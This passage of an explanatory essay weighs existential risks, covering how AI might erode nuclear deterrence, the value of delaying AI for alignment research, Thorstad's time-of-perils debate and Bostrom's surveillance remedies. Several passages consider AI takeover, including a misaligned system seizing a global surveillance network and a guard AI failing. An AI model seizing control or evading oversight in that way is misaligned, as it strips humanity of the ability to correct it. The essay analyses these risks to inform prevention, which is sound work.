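| Nuclear war | Up by 0.001 points |
| All state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters | Up by 0.003 points |
| Other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics | Up by about 0.08 points |

On these figures, delay is clearly worthwhile. Alignment research reduces risk by about 300 times as much as all the state risks together add. McAleese concludes that if the state risks were the only other dangers, humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much risk.

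A higher estimate of nuclear risk would not easily reverse this. Sandberg's crisis calculation gives a 0.5% chance of war each year. If 2% of such wars ended humanity's potential, as Ord supposes, each year's delay would add 0.01 percentage points of existential risk, a hundredth of the one-point gain. Even if every war did so, the added risk would be half a point. Laplace's rule gives a 1.2% yearly chance of war, at which more than 80% of wars would have to end humanity's potential for the nuclear risk alone to cancel the gain.

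The estimate for alignment research is much easier to challenge. McAleese argues that his guesses need to be right only to within a factor of ten, because the risks he compares differ by much more than that. This is true when he compares AI with nuclear weapons, but not when he compares it with other new technologies. If a year of research lowered AI risk by only 0.1 points, the gain would barely exceed the 0.08 points added by those technologies. His starting figure is also high compared with Ord's. Several forecasts he cites give a 50% chance of human-level or transformative AI by about 2040. His model would still put the risk at 32% then, while Ord puts it at 20% if people build such systems.

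The benefit of a delay also depends on which work stops. If alignment research stops along with AI development, the delay brings no benefit. If companies pause AI development but chips keep getting cheaper, many more groups may be able to build dangerous systems when the pause ends. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang and suggests that slowing chip progress too could prevent it.

McAleese also considers the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and other new technologies have an 8% chance, the total risk is about 17% when the others come first. It falls to 10% if AI comes first and an aligned system then removes the other dangers. But each year of missed research would add a point to the risk, so this benefit of about seven points would disappear if people had to build AI more than seven years earlier to get it. McAleese prefers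 to slow down the dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect people.

The model counts only existential catastrophes. If aligned AI would have prevented a nuclear war, delaying it could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths without much changing the model's total, as long as civilisation eventually recovered.

### Could AI expose hidden nuclear forces?

AI might also raise the chance of nuclear war long before anyone builds a superintelligence. Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker could remove this capability by destroying all the victim's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry launch orders, or shooting down the weapons launched in retaliation.

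AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and radar satellites that look for wakes. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which are hard to find because they keep moving. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and software trained on pictures of the trucks could search this material quickly. Narrowing the search area would also reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy whatever was in it.

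Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued that deterrence will probably survive this in an interview recorded in November 2025 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Their main reason is that a disarming attack has to succeed almost completely. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single boat could be disastrous. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all.

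Submarines are also very hard to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are enormous and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Countries can confuse a search by playing recordings of submarines underwater, and they can hide missile trucks under netting or build decoys. A country therefore does not need AI as good as its rival's to protect its weapons.

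Lalwani and Winter-Levy are less sure about cyberattacks. An AI-assisted attack might disable early warning systems or delay launch orders long enough for the attacker to find more of the target's weapons. But nobody can test such an attack on the real network without risking discovery, and a government that detected the test might think a nuclear attack was beginning. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

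Missile defence looks no easier. Lalwani and Winter-Levy mention a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. An attacker can add cheap decoys to its missiles, and the defender then has to identify the real warheads or build many more interceptors.

An attack that would leave some warheads intact might still tempt some governments. Destroying 90% of China's 620 or so warheads would leave about 60. Many academics think the chance of losing even a few cities is enough to deter an attack, but American policy has long aimed to limit the damage in a war, on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. So even AI that cannot win a nuclear war might make a first strike look more attractive in a crisis.

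### When one country has much better AI

Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case depends on countries having time to respond to each other's advances. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could outpace its rivals. In his view, disarming attacks are physically possible but have been too expensive to be practical. He thinks AI could make it ten times cheaper to develop and build military hardware by the mid-2030s.

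In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a country can always add missiles more cheaply than its rival can add defences. If AI lowered the price of an interceptor to $100,000, interceptors would become cheaper than missiles. The leading country could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, watch the oceans with satellites and follow submarines with underwater drones. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads. He thinks a disarming attack might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

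Pimpale's figures do not show that costs would fall that far. A tenfold saving would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and cutting it to $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. He supports his forecast with the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and administration make up about 49% to 69% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. He expects more savings because suppliers' prices also include a lot of engineering work, but a tenfold reduction would require large savings in production as well.

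A very fast improvement in AI would still be dangerous. Winter-Levy accepts that it could open "windows of vulnerability", in which one country's abilities improve faster than others can protect their weapons. As a partial precedent, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Rivals might not notice software that made better use of data the United States already had, as they would thousands of new satellites.

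Even so, a government would have to trust an untested system enough to start a nuclear war, and armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were. A successful disarming attack therefore seems unlikely, though it would be more likely if one country got far ahead very quickly.

### Fear and faster decisions

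Fear of losing its deterrent may be enough to make a government behave dangerously. Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals, leave less time for decisions and rely more on launching missiles before enemy warheads land. Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence is safer than he does, but they worry about similar reactions. For example, missile trucks that drive faster are more likely to crash. A government that expects an attack on its communications might let junior officers launch weapons, which makes retaliation more certain but an unauthorised launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries take when they add AI to their nuclear forces.

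This could matter most during false alarms. In 1983 Petrov had time to doubt his computer and a reason to do so. An officer with less time, using a system that is usually right, might not question it. Governments can promise to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they have no agreed definition of human control and no way to enforce such a promise. Without a definition, a person who has only two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation could count as being in control.

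Nobody knows how much these changes would raise the chance of war. Suppose they raised the chance of a crisis like Cuba ending in nuclear war from one in three to one in two. Sandberg's calculation would then give a 52% chance of at least one nuclear war in a century, instead of 38%. If 2% of those wars were existential catastrophes, nuclear war's direct contribution to existential risk would rise only from about 0.8% to 1%. In absolute terms, the danger of mass death would rise much more than the danger of extinction or permanent collapse.

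Nuclear deterrence could also make AI less dangerous. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but cannot force it to give up what it cares about most. If nuclear weapons would similarly protect China or Russia from an American lead in AI, all three countries have less reason to rush. But if governments expect AI to make deterrence useless, they have reason to race and to sabotage each other's projects.

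### AI after a nuclear war

A nuclear war could delay advanced AI by decades, especially if it destroyed the few factories that make the best chips. But in McAleese's model, a delay helps only because it allows more alignment research. A war that killed or scattered the researchers would delay the danger without reducing it. Survivors might also rebuild AI faster than people first developed it, because they would probably still have some of the published research.

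The survivors of a nuclear war might also be less careful. McAleese suggests that people suffering from severe climate change could be desperate enough to try risky technologies, and the survivors would have at least as much reason to try them. They might want AI to run farms and hospitals, or to defend them against the country that had attacked them. War would also make it harder for governments to agree on limits on AI or inspect each other's data centres. Even a war without nuclear weapons could have some of these effects.

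Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if there is no nuclear war, and a 15% chance after a war that humanity survives. If 2% of nuclear wars are existential catastrophes in themselves, a war adds about two percentage points to the total risk directly and nearly five more by making AI more dangerous. The indirect effect is more than twice as large, however likely war is. The 15% is invented, but the example shows how nuclear weapons could harm humanity's prospects mainly by leaving people less able to handle AI.

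Ord doubts that double catastrophes add much to the total risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is only one in 10,000. He was discussing climate change and pandemics, but the point also applies to nuclear war and AI if nuclear war is unlikely. At Ord's estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale war this century, the extra AI risk in the example adds about 0.25 percentage points to the total, compared with nearly two points at the 38% from Sandberg's calculation.

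A nuclear war could instead lower the odds of AI takeover, because the survivors might be much stricter about dangerous technology. The superpowers became more cooperative after the Cuban missile crisis, but Hiroshima did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

The software that helps an attacker find missile trucks could also help inspectors count them. It could compare satellite images with the numbers a country declares, and detect new silos or unusual vehicle movements. This would be useful now that New START has expired, though satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile.

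Treaty inspectors need to know how many launchers a country has, while an attacker needs to know where they are at a particular moment. Governments could therefore agree to let inspectors use images that are several days old. A country could still use its own satellites for targeting, and the better those satellites became, the less willing its rivals might be to leave their launchers in view.

AI might also help recognise some false alarms by comparing data from different sensors faster than people can. In 1979 officers checked raw data from satellites and radars before calling off the alert, and software could speed up that kind of work. This would help only if governments used the time saved to think for longer, not to plan a faster launch.

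Negotiators could use AI to translate documents or look for compromises. There is less reason to expect this to help much, because arms control talks usually fail when governments want different things. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) accept that AI could help people respond to existential risks, but focus on how it could make those risks worse.

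### Risk factors

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that today's AI could increase existential risk even if nobody builds a system capable of takeover. A risk factor is something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. The belief that the United States and China are in an AI race could be a risk factor if it discourages cooperation, persuades developers to neglect safety, and diverts money into autonomous weapons.

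Ord's main example is war between great powers. He estimates that total existential risk would fall by about a tenth if such a war were certain not to happen in the next hundred years. Since he puts the total at one in six, great-power war accounts for about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. That is about 17 times the risk he assigns to nuclear war in his table. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of such a war at about one in three over roughly the next 30 years.

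Ord's table already includes the 1.7 points, spread across its entries for AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, so adding them separately would count the same catastrophes twice.

Credits of this kind need not add up to the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that happens only if the great powers go to war and careless developers release a dangerous AI system during the fighting. Preventing either the war or the release would remove the whole 10%, so each cause gets credit for 10 percentage points, and the two credits add up to 20. If people prevent the war, making the developers careful as well would not reduce this risk any further.

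However, if either of two causes would be enough for a catastrophe, and both are present in the same 10% of futures, removing only one does not reduce the risk because the other still causes the catastrophe.

| How the two causes are related | Total risk | Credit for removing each one alone | Sum of the credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent 10% risks | 19% | 9 points | 18 points |
| Both present in the same 10% of futures, either one enough | 10% | 0 points | 0 points |
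| Both needed for a single 10% risk | 10% | 10 points | 20 points |

This method helps compare what people could achieve by working on different problems. By Ord's estimates, someone who could prevent a great-power war would reduce existential risk far more than someone who could stop every asteroid. But he warned Wiblin and colleagues that the method could mislead people. Almost everything a government does affects the chance of war a little, so people could use the method to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. One person might also achieve more by working on a smaller risk that few others are studying.

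## Does the run of threats ever end?

The odds of surviving every threat approach zero if each century is as dangerous as the last, but they may not if the danger falls. Humanity's long-term prospects therefore depend less on how many threats arrive this century than on how the risk changes afterwards.

### What endless survival requires

At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, and its chance of surviving longer keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose that the risk halves each century, from one in six to one in 12, then one in 24, and so on. The chance of surviving every century is

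$$\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{11}{12}\times\frac{23}{24}\times\cdots\approx 0.70$$

Most of the danger in this example comes early. The first two centuries reduce the chance of survival to 76%, and all later centuries together lower it by only another six percentage points.

A risk that falls towards zero can still make the end of civilisation certain if it falls too slowly. If the risk is one in six in the first century, one in 12 in the second, one in 18 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is zero, though the chance of surviving the first 3,000 years is about one half.

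| Risk in successive centuries | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 ... | 16% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/18, 1/24 ... | 60% | 28% | 0% |
| 1/6, 1/12, 1/24, 1/48 ... | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The general rule is that humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if the risk in every century is below 100% and all the risks add up to a finite number. If $r_i$ is the risk in century $i$, assuming that humanity reaches it, then

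$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r_i)>0\quad\text{exactly when every } r_i<1 \text{ and } \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}r_i<\infty$$

This works because, when the risks are small, the chance of survival is roughly $e$ to the power of minus their sum. The halving risks add up to one third. The sum of the slowly falling risks grows without limit, because centuries 100 to 1,000 add about as much risk as centuries 10 to 100.

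Nobody needs to plan for eternity, and a constant risk is tolerable over a limited period if it is very low. A risk of one in a million per century would give humanity only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to be about one in 100 million per century.

### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan described how the risk might fall. He imagined that many planets produce intelligent species, which discover science and quickly acquire the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do with that power and get through what he called the "time of perils", while others perish.

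Researchers now use his phrase for the hypothesis that existential risk is high at present and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the current period. Ord holds a version of it, since he expects a period as dangerous as this one to last only a handful of centuries. The hypothesis does not predict that humanity will survive that long. At a risk of 20% per century, the chance of reaching safety is 64% if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty.

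If the hypothesis is right, the five-step argument wrongly assumes that the run of threats is endless. Humanity would have to survive only the threats that arrive before the risk falls, and there might be few of them.

### Thorstad's challenge

In Thorstad's simplest calculation, removing all of this century's risk is worth one extra century, however high the risk. In *High risk, low reward*, he tries several ways of making the benefit larger, and finds that when risk is high, the benefit becomes very large only if the risk will soon fall.

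One option is to compare cuts of equal size in percentage points, since cutting a risk from 20% to 10% may be much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But by this comparison, a cut is worth less when risk is high. If later centuries stay as dangerous as before, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% adds a twentieth of a century to humanity's expected future. Cutting it from 2% to 1% adds half a century, because humanity can expect to last much longer when each later century carries a 2% risk.

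Later centuries might also be worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them and have better lives. Or people might find a way to reduce the risk in all future centuries at once. The table shows what a 10% cut in the risk (from 20% to 18%, for example) is worth under each assumption, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
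|---|---|---|
| Every century has the same value | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The tenth century is worth 10 times the first | 0.5 | 50 |
| The tenth century is worth 100 times the first | 4.5 | 49,950 |
| Every century has the same value, and the cut applies to all of them | 0.6 | 56 |

The more generous assumptions raise the value of reducing the risk, but they raise it far more for someone who thinks the risk is already low. If the risk is 20% per century, even cutting it by 90% in every future century is worth only 45 times the value of the present century.

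A time of perils has a much larger effect on the value of reducing risk. Here is the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

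The cut in risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad accepts that some precautions against catastrophe may be worth the money for the sake of people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. He denies only that high risk makes such work astronomically valuable, unless there is good reason to expect the risk to fall.

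### A tiny reduction that is really a huge one

This problem is easy to miss in some famous estimates. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to about $10^{16}$ lives. If an existential catastrophe would prevent all those lives, reducing its probability by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives.

But as Eevee and Thorstad (2023) point out in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, this means reducing the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten million centuries. At any constant risk per century that people usually discuss, this chance is practically 100%. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting a billion years, the risk in every century has to be about 1.8 in a million. (The post gives 1.6, but its formula yields 1.8.) Someone who now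 puts the risk at 20% per century would need it to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

Joe Benton replied that this assumes a constant risk. He thinks there is a substantial chance that the dangerous period humanity is in will be fairly short, and he gives an example in which it lasts ten centuries. If the risk is 20% in each of those centuries and disappears afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one part in 100 million saves, on average, about 2.7 million of the future lives Bostrom estimates. Benton divides his own result by 20 to allow for doubt about the model. Doing the same here would still leave about 130,000 lives.

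Another commenter, Dan Keys, divided the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving the rest of the billion years. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% then adds one chance in 100 million of surviving the full billion years. That seems much more achievable than making every century 100,000 times safer.

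Thorstad answered that people still need reasons for the probabilities they put into such models. He asks why the risk should fall if technology causes most of it and is improving rapidly. The replies show that a constant rate poorly describes a future that might become safe. But nearly all of the value in the 2.7 million figure comes from assuming that the danger ends after ten centuries, and the calculation gives no evidence for that.

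### Will people become wiser?

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord agrees, and compares humanity to a young person who may still acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Laws and institutions can make a group more patient than its members, so a civilisation could have these virtues even if its members were no better than people today.

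*High risk, low reward* objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such virtues should grow quickly or how much safer they would make the world. On unity, Thorstad points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. A world government would protect at most 20 times as many people as any of these countries does, so it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk. But a fall from 20% per century to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction. On patience, he doubts that voters would keep a government that cared much more about the distant future than they did.

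A united world would care more about preventing nuclear war and would also have no rival powers to fight one, except in a civil war. The risk from nuclear weapons may not need to fall so far in any case. Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for the next hundred years is already as low as the 0.1% in the table. The higher figure of about 0.8%, based on Sandberg's crisis calculation, would have to fall by a factor of eight. Better communications, smaller arsenals and longer decision times might achieve that, but governments would have to maintain these safeguards for centuries, and New START lasted only 15 years.

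Institutions might have only a few years to learn how to handle AI. But if takeover is mainly a danger of the transition to very capable AI, they might not have to stay vigilant for ever, as they would with nuclear weapons. A limited period of danger helps only if people become wiser before they build such systems, and most of the trends that Sagan and Ord hope for are slow.

### Will people become richer and safer?

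In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason for optimism. Countries often pollute more as they industrialise, then clean up once they are rich, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. As people get richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become more willing to pay for safety.

In Aschenbrenner's model, existential risk at time $t$ depends on the output of consumer goods, $C_t$, and the output of safety, $H_t$:

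$$\delta_t=\delta\,C_t^{\epsilon}H_t^{-\beta}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and $\beta$ measures how strongly safety lowers it. If both equal 1, doubling consumption and safety together leaves the risk unchanged, while doubling safety alone halves it. Aschenbrenner proves that if people's desire for more consumption weakens fast enough, and consumption does not raise risk much more strongly than safety lowers it, a society that spends its resources in the best way will drive the risk towards zero and might then survive for billions of years. One participant in the online discussion of Thorstad's 2022 paper suspected, without checking the proof, that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and quickly.

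Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it applies to the largest risks. Greenhouse gases come from consumption, whereas engineered pandemics and AI takeover would come from new technology. A society could consume less and still invent something lethal. Safety research can also create new dangers. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such machines now would be a bad idea.

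The model also assumes that societies spend their money well. In reality, each country pays the full cost of its own precautions, while most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people not yet born. For example, Bostrom estimates that eliminating all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion during the Cold War and made everyone safer, but the superpowers made only limited cuts.

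### Would settling other planets help?

Sagan thought that a civilisation must eventually settle other planets to last, because a single disaster could destroy it if it stayed on one. Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to colonise Mars.

Suppose humanity lives in ten self-sufficient settlements, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wiped out in a century. The chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in 10 million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a single disaster that wipes out every settlement, the total risk is still about 1%. The benefit of more settlements therefore depends on which dangers can spread between them.

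An asteroid that hit Earth would spare a settlement on Mars, but Ord puts the natural risks at about one in 10,000 over the next century, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate for all existential risks. A nuclear war on Earth might also spare Mars, unless the settlers took part in it. But the settlers would need to make their own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, or they would die when supplies from Earth stopped coming.

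Mars would offer much less protection from AI takeover. A radio signal from Earth can reach Mars in under half an hour, and the settlers would depend on computers for almost everything. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent system that controls all life on Earth but cannot deal with a few stubborn Martian colonists. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but nobody will build those for a very long time. Some writers think expansion into space would create new military rivalries and so increase the risk.

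### AI as the last threat

AI itself might also end the dangerous period. An aligned AI might detect engineered viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival system. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but does not assess it. This is a large gap in his case, because aligned AI is the only one of these proposals that could plausibly reduce most kinds of risk within decades.

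Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up Sagan's theme in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He recalls a scene from *Contact*, the film of Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He imagines thousands of worlds on which a species industrialises, invents nuclear weapons and, if it survives those, faces its "hardest and final challenge" when it learns to build thinking machines. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

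Amodei's essay gives reasons to doubt that AI would be the final challenge. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he expects AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, and he lists dangers that could follow even if people solve the main problems of AI safety. Attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable or hungry for power. AI systems might found new religions, or direct people's lives so closely that people lose their freedom. Amodei hopes trustworthy AI would help people anticipate and prevent such problems, but says this is not guaranteed.

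To guard against nuclear war, an AI system would have to control the weapons, help defend against them, or persuade the nine nuclear-armed governments to give them up. The period before it succeeded could be especially dangerous, because rivals who feared being disarmed might attack or sabotage the project.

A guard cannot protect humanity from the first AI takeover, because people must first build an aligned system to act as the guard. After that, it might prevent later takeovers by stopping other developers from building misaligned systems. But people would be relying on a single safeguard. If it had a constant 0.1% chance per century of failing disastrously, because of a hidden flaw or because somebody seized control of it, humanity's chance of survival would fall to one half after about 69,000 years. That risk is far lower than one in six per century, but humanity could survive indefinitely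 only if the guard also kept becoming more reliable.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom looked for protection that would work even if humanity drew a black ball from his urn of inventions. He thinks the most obvious measures would not be enough. His easy nukes story shows why secrecy and restrictions on materials might fail. The threat of severe punishment would not deter people who are willing to die.

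Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would also reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose devastating civilisation with a new weapon could take anywhere from one attacker to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers then prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would lower this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%.

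Like McAleese, he would delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Even if people will eventually invent everything they can, it is better to have the vaccine before the virus. But the policy works only where protection is possible. He suspects there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons, in which case the world will remain vulnerable to them.

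That leaves two general remedies. The first, preventive policing, would let governments stop almost any individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. If software flags something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can speak to the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output.

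The other remedy is global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. A world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them, or it could keep a small arsenal to deter cheating. Preventive policing alone would do little to prevent nuclear war, because the people who control the weapons also control the police. Bostrom notes that governments with more power over their citizens have often fought bloodier wars.

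Preventing an AI takeover would require police to look for secret training runs and a world authority to make sure that no country sheltered them. But software would do most of the watching. A misaligned system that gained control of the surveillance network would know where everyone was and what they were planning, so surveillance meant to prevent a takeover could make one much easier.

Bostrom thinks waiting for a clear warning before building these systems would be risky. A surveillance network would take years to build, but a dangerous recipe could spread online within hours. Governments could build the network in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that even this would make oppression more likely.

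### The danger of a permanent tyranny

Bostrom himself raises the main objection to his remedies, which is that despots could use surveillance to crush any rebellion and a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a terrible ideology took over that government, no other country would exist as an example of a better life. By Ord's definition, a tyranny that nobody could ever escape would be an existential catastrophe, so these remedies could cause what they are meant to prevent.

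AI strengthens this objection. Amodei points out that today's dictators need people to carry out their orders, and some people refuse. A dictator with loyal AI systems and autonomous weapons would not need those people. He also warns that several such regimes could exist side by side, each too strong for its own people to overthrow.

The case for such a drastic remedy is weakest if the time of perils would soon end without it. As a rough illustration, suppose the remedy reduces existential risk to 1% per century but has a 50% chance of creating a permanent tyranny at the start. The chance of avoiding both existential catastrophe and tyranny for ten centuries is then about 45%. Without the remedy, the chance of surviving that long is 16% if the risk stays at one in six per century, and 70% if it starts there and halves each century. The 50% is an invented figure, and nobody has a reliable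 way to estimate the real one.

Bostrom argues only that the possibility of a black ball is one more reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which people have to weigh against other reasons. He doesn't say whether they should be strengthened on balance. Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept such a regime, but asks whether they could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while protecting freedom at least as well as today's laws do. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not necessarily a mathematical proof.

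He is somewhat encouraged that Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done little harm with far more information than the East German secret police ever had. He also notes that existing systems have had little outside oversight, so there is obvious room for improvement. But all three organisations operate under courts, elections and a fairly free press, so their record is weak evidence of what a world government would do with the same information if nobody could vote it out.

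### One threat at a time, or all of them?

Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity will fail in the long run without "a real game-changer", and doubts that reducing individual risks can solve the problem. This is a reason to work on general protection, such as institutions that respond quickly to any new danger, instead of dealing with each threat as it comes.

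Whether it is better to eliminate one threat or to build general protection against all of them depends on how many threats are still to come. Suppose humanity faces ten independent threats, each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Its chance of surviving them all is 35%. Eliminating one threat raises that to 39%, while general protection that lowers each risk from 10% to 8% raises it to 43%. If there are only two threats, eliminating one raises the chance of survival from 81% to 90%, while the same general protection raises it only to 85%. As a rule of thumb, when there are $n$ equal threats, general protection is better than eliminating one of them if it cuts each risk by more than about $1/n$ of its original size.

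Real threats are not equally large. AI accounts for about half of the total risk in Ord's table, so general protection would have to halve every risk to do as much as eliminating the risk from AI. Neither is likely to be possible, but someone who accepts Ord's figures might concentrate on AI for this reason, even if they expect many later threats. An institution that takes decades to mature would also come too late if AI arrived within years.

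Many protections help with some threats and not others. Food that can be produced without much sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, but it would not restrain a misaligned AI. Hotlines between governments could help in a nuclear crisis or after an AI accident that one country might mistake for an attack. AI alignment research has a narrower purpose, but stored food and diplomacy cannot replace it.

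Working on one threat at a time is also risky, because reducing one danger can increase another. Amodei warns that developing AI slowly and carefully may let authoritarian countries get ahead, but that the tools democracies build to stay ahead could help their own leaders seize power. He also warns that overreacting to bioterrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Someone responsible for only one of these dangers might count such a policy as a success, so governments also need people who consider all of them together and have the authority to change the policy.
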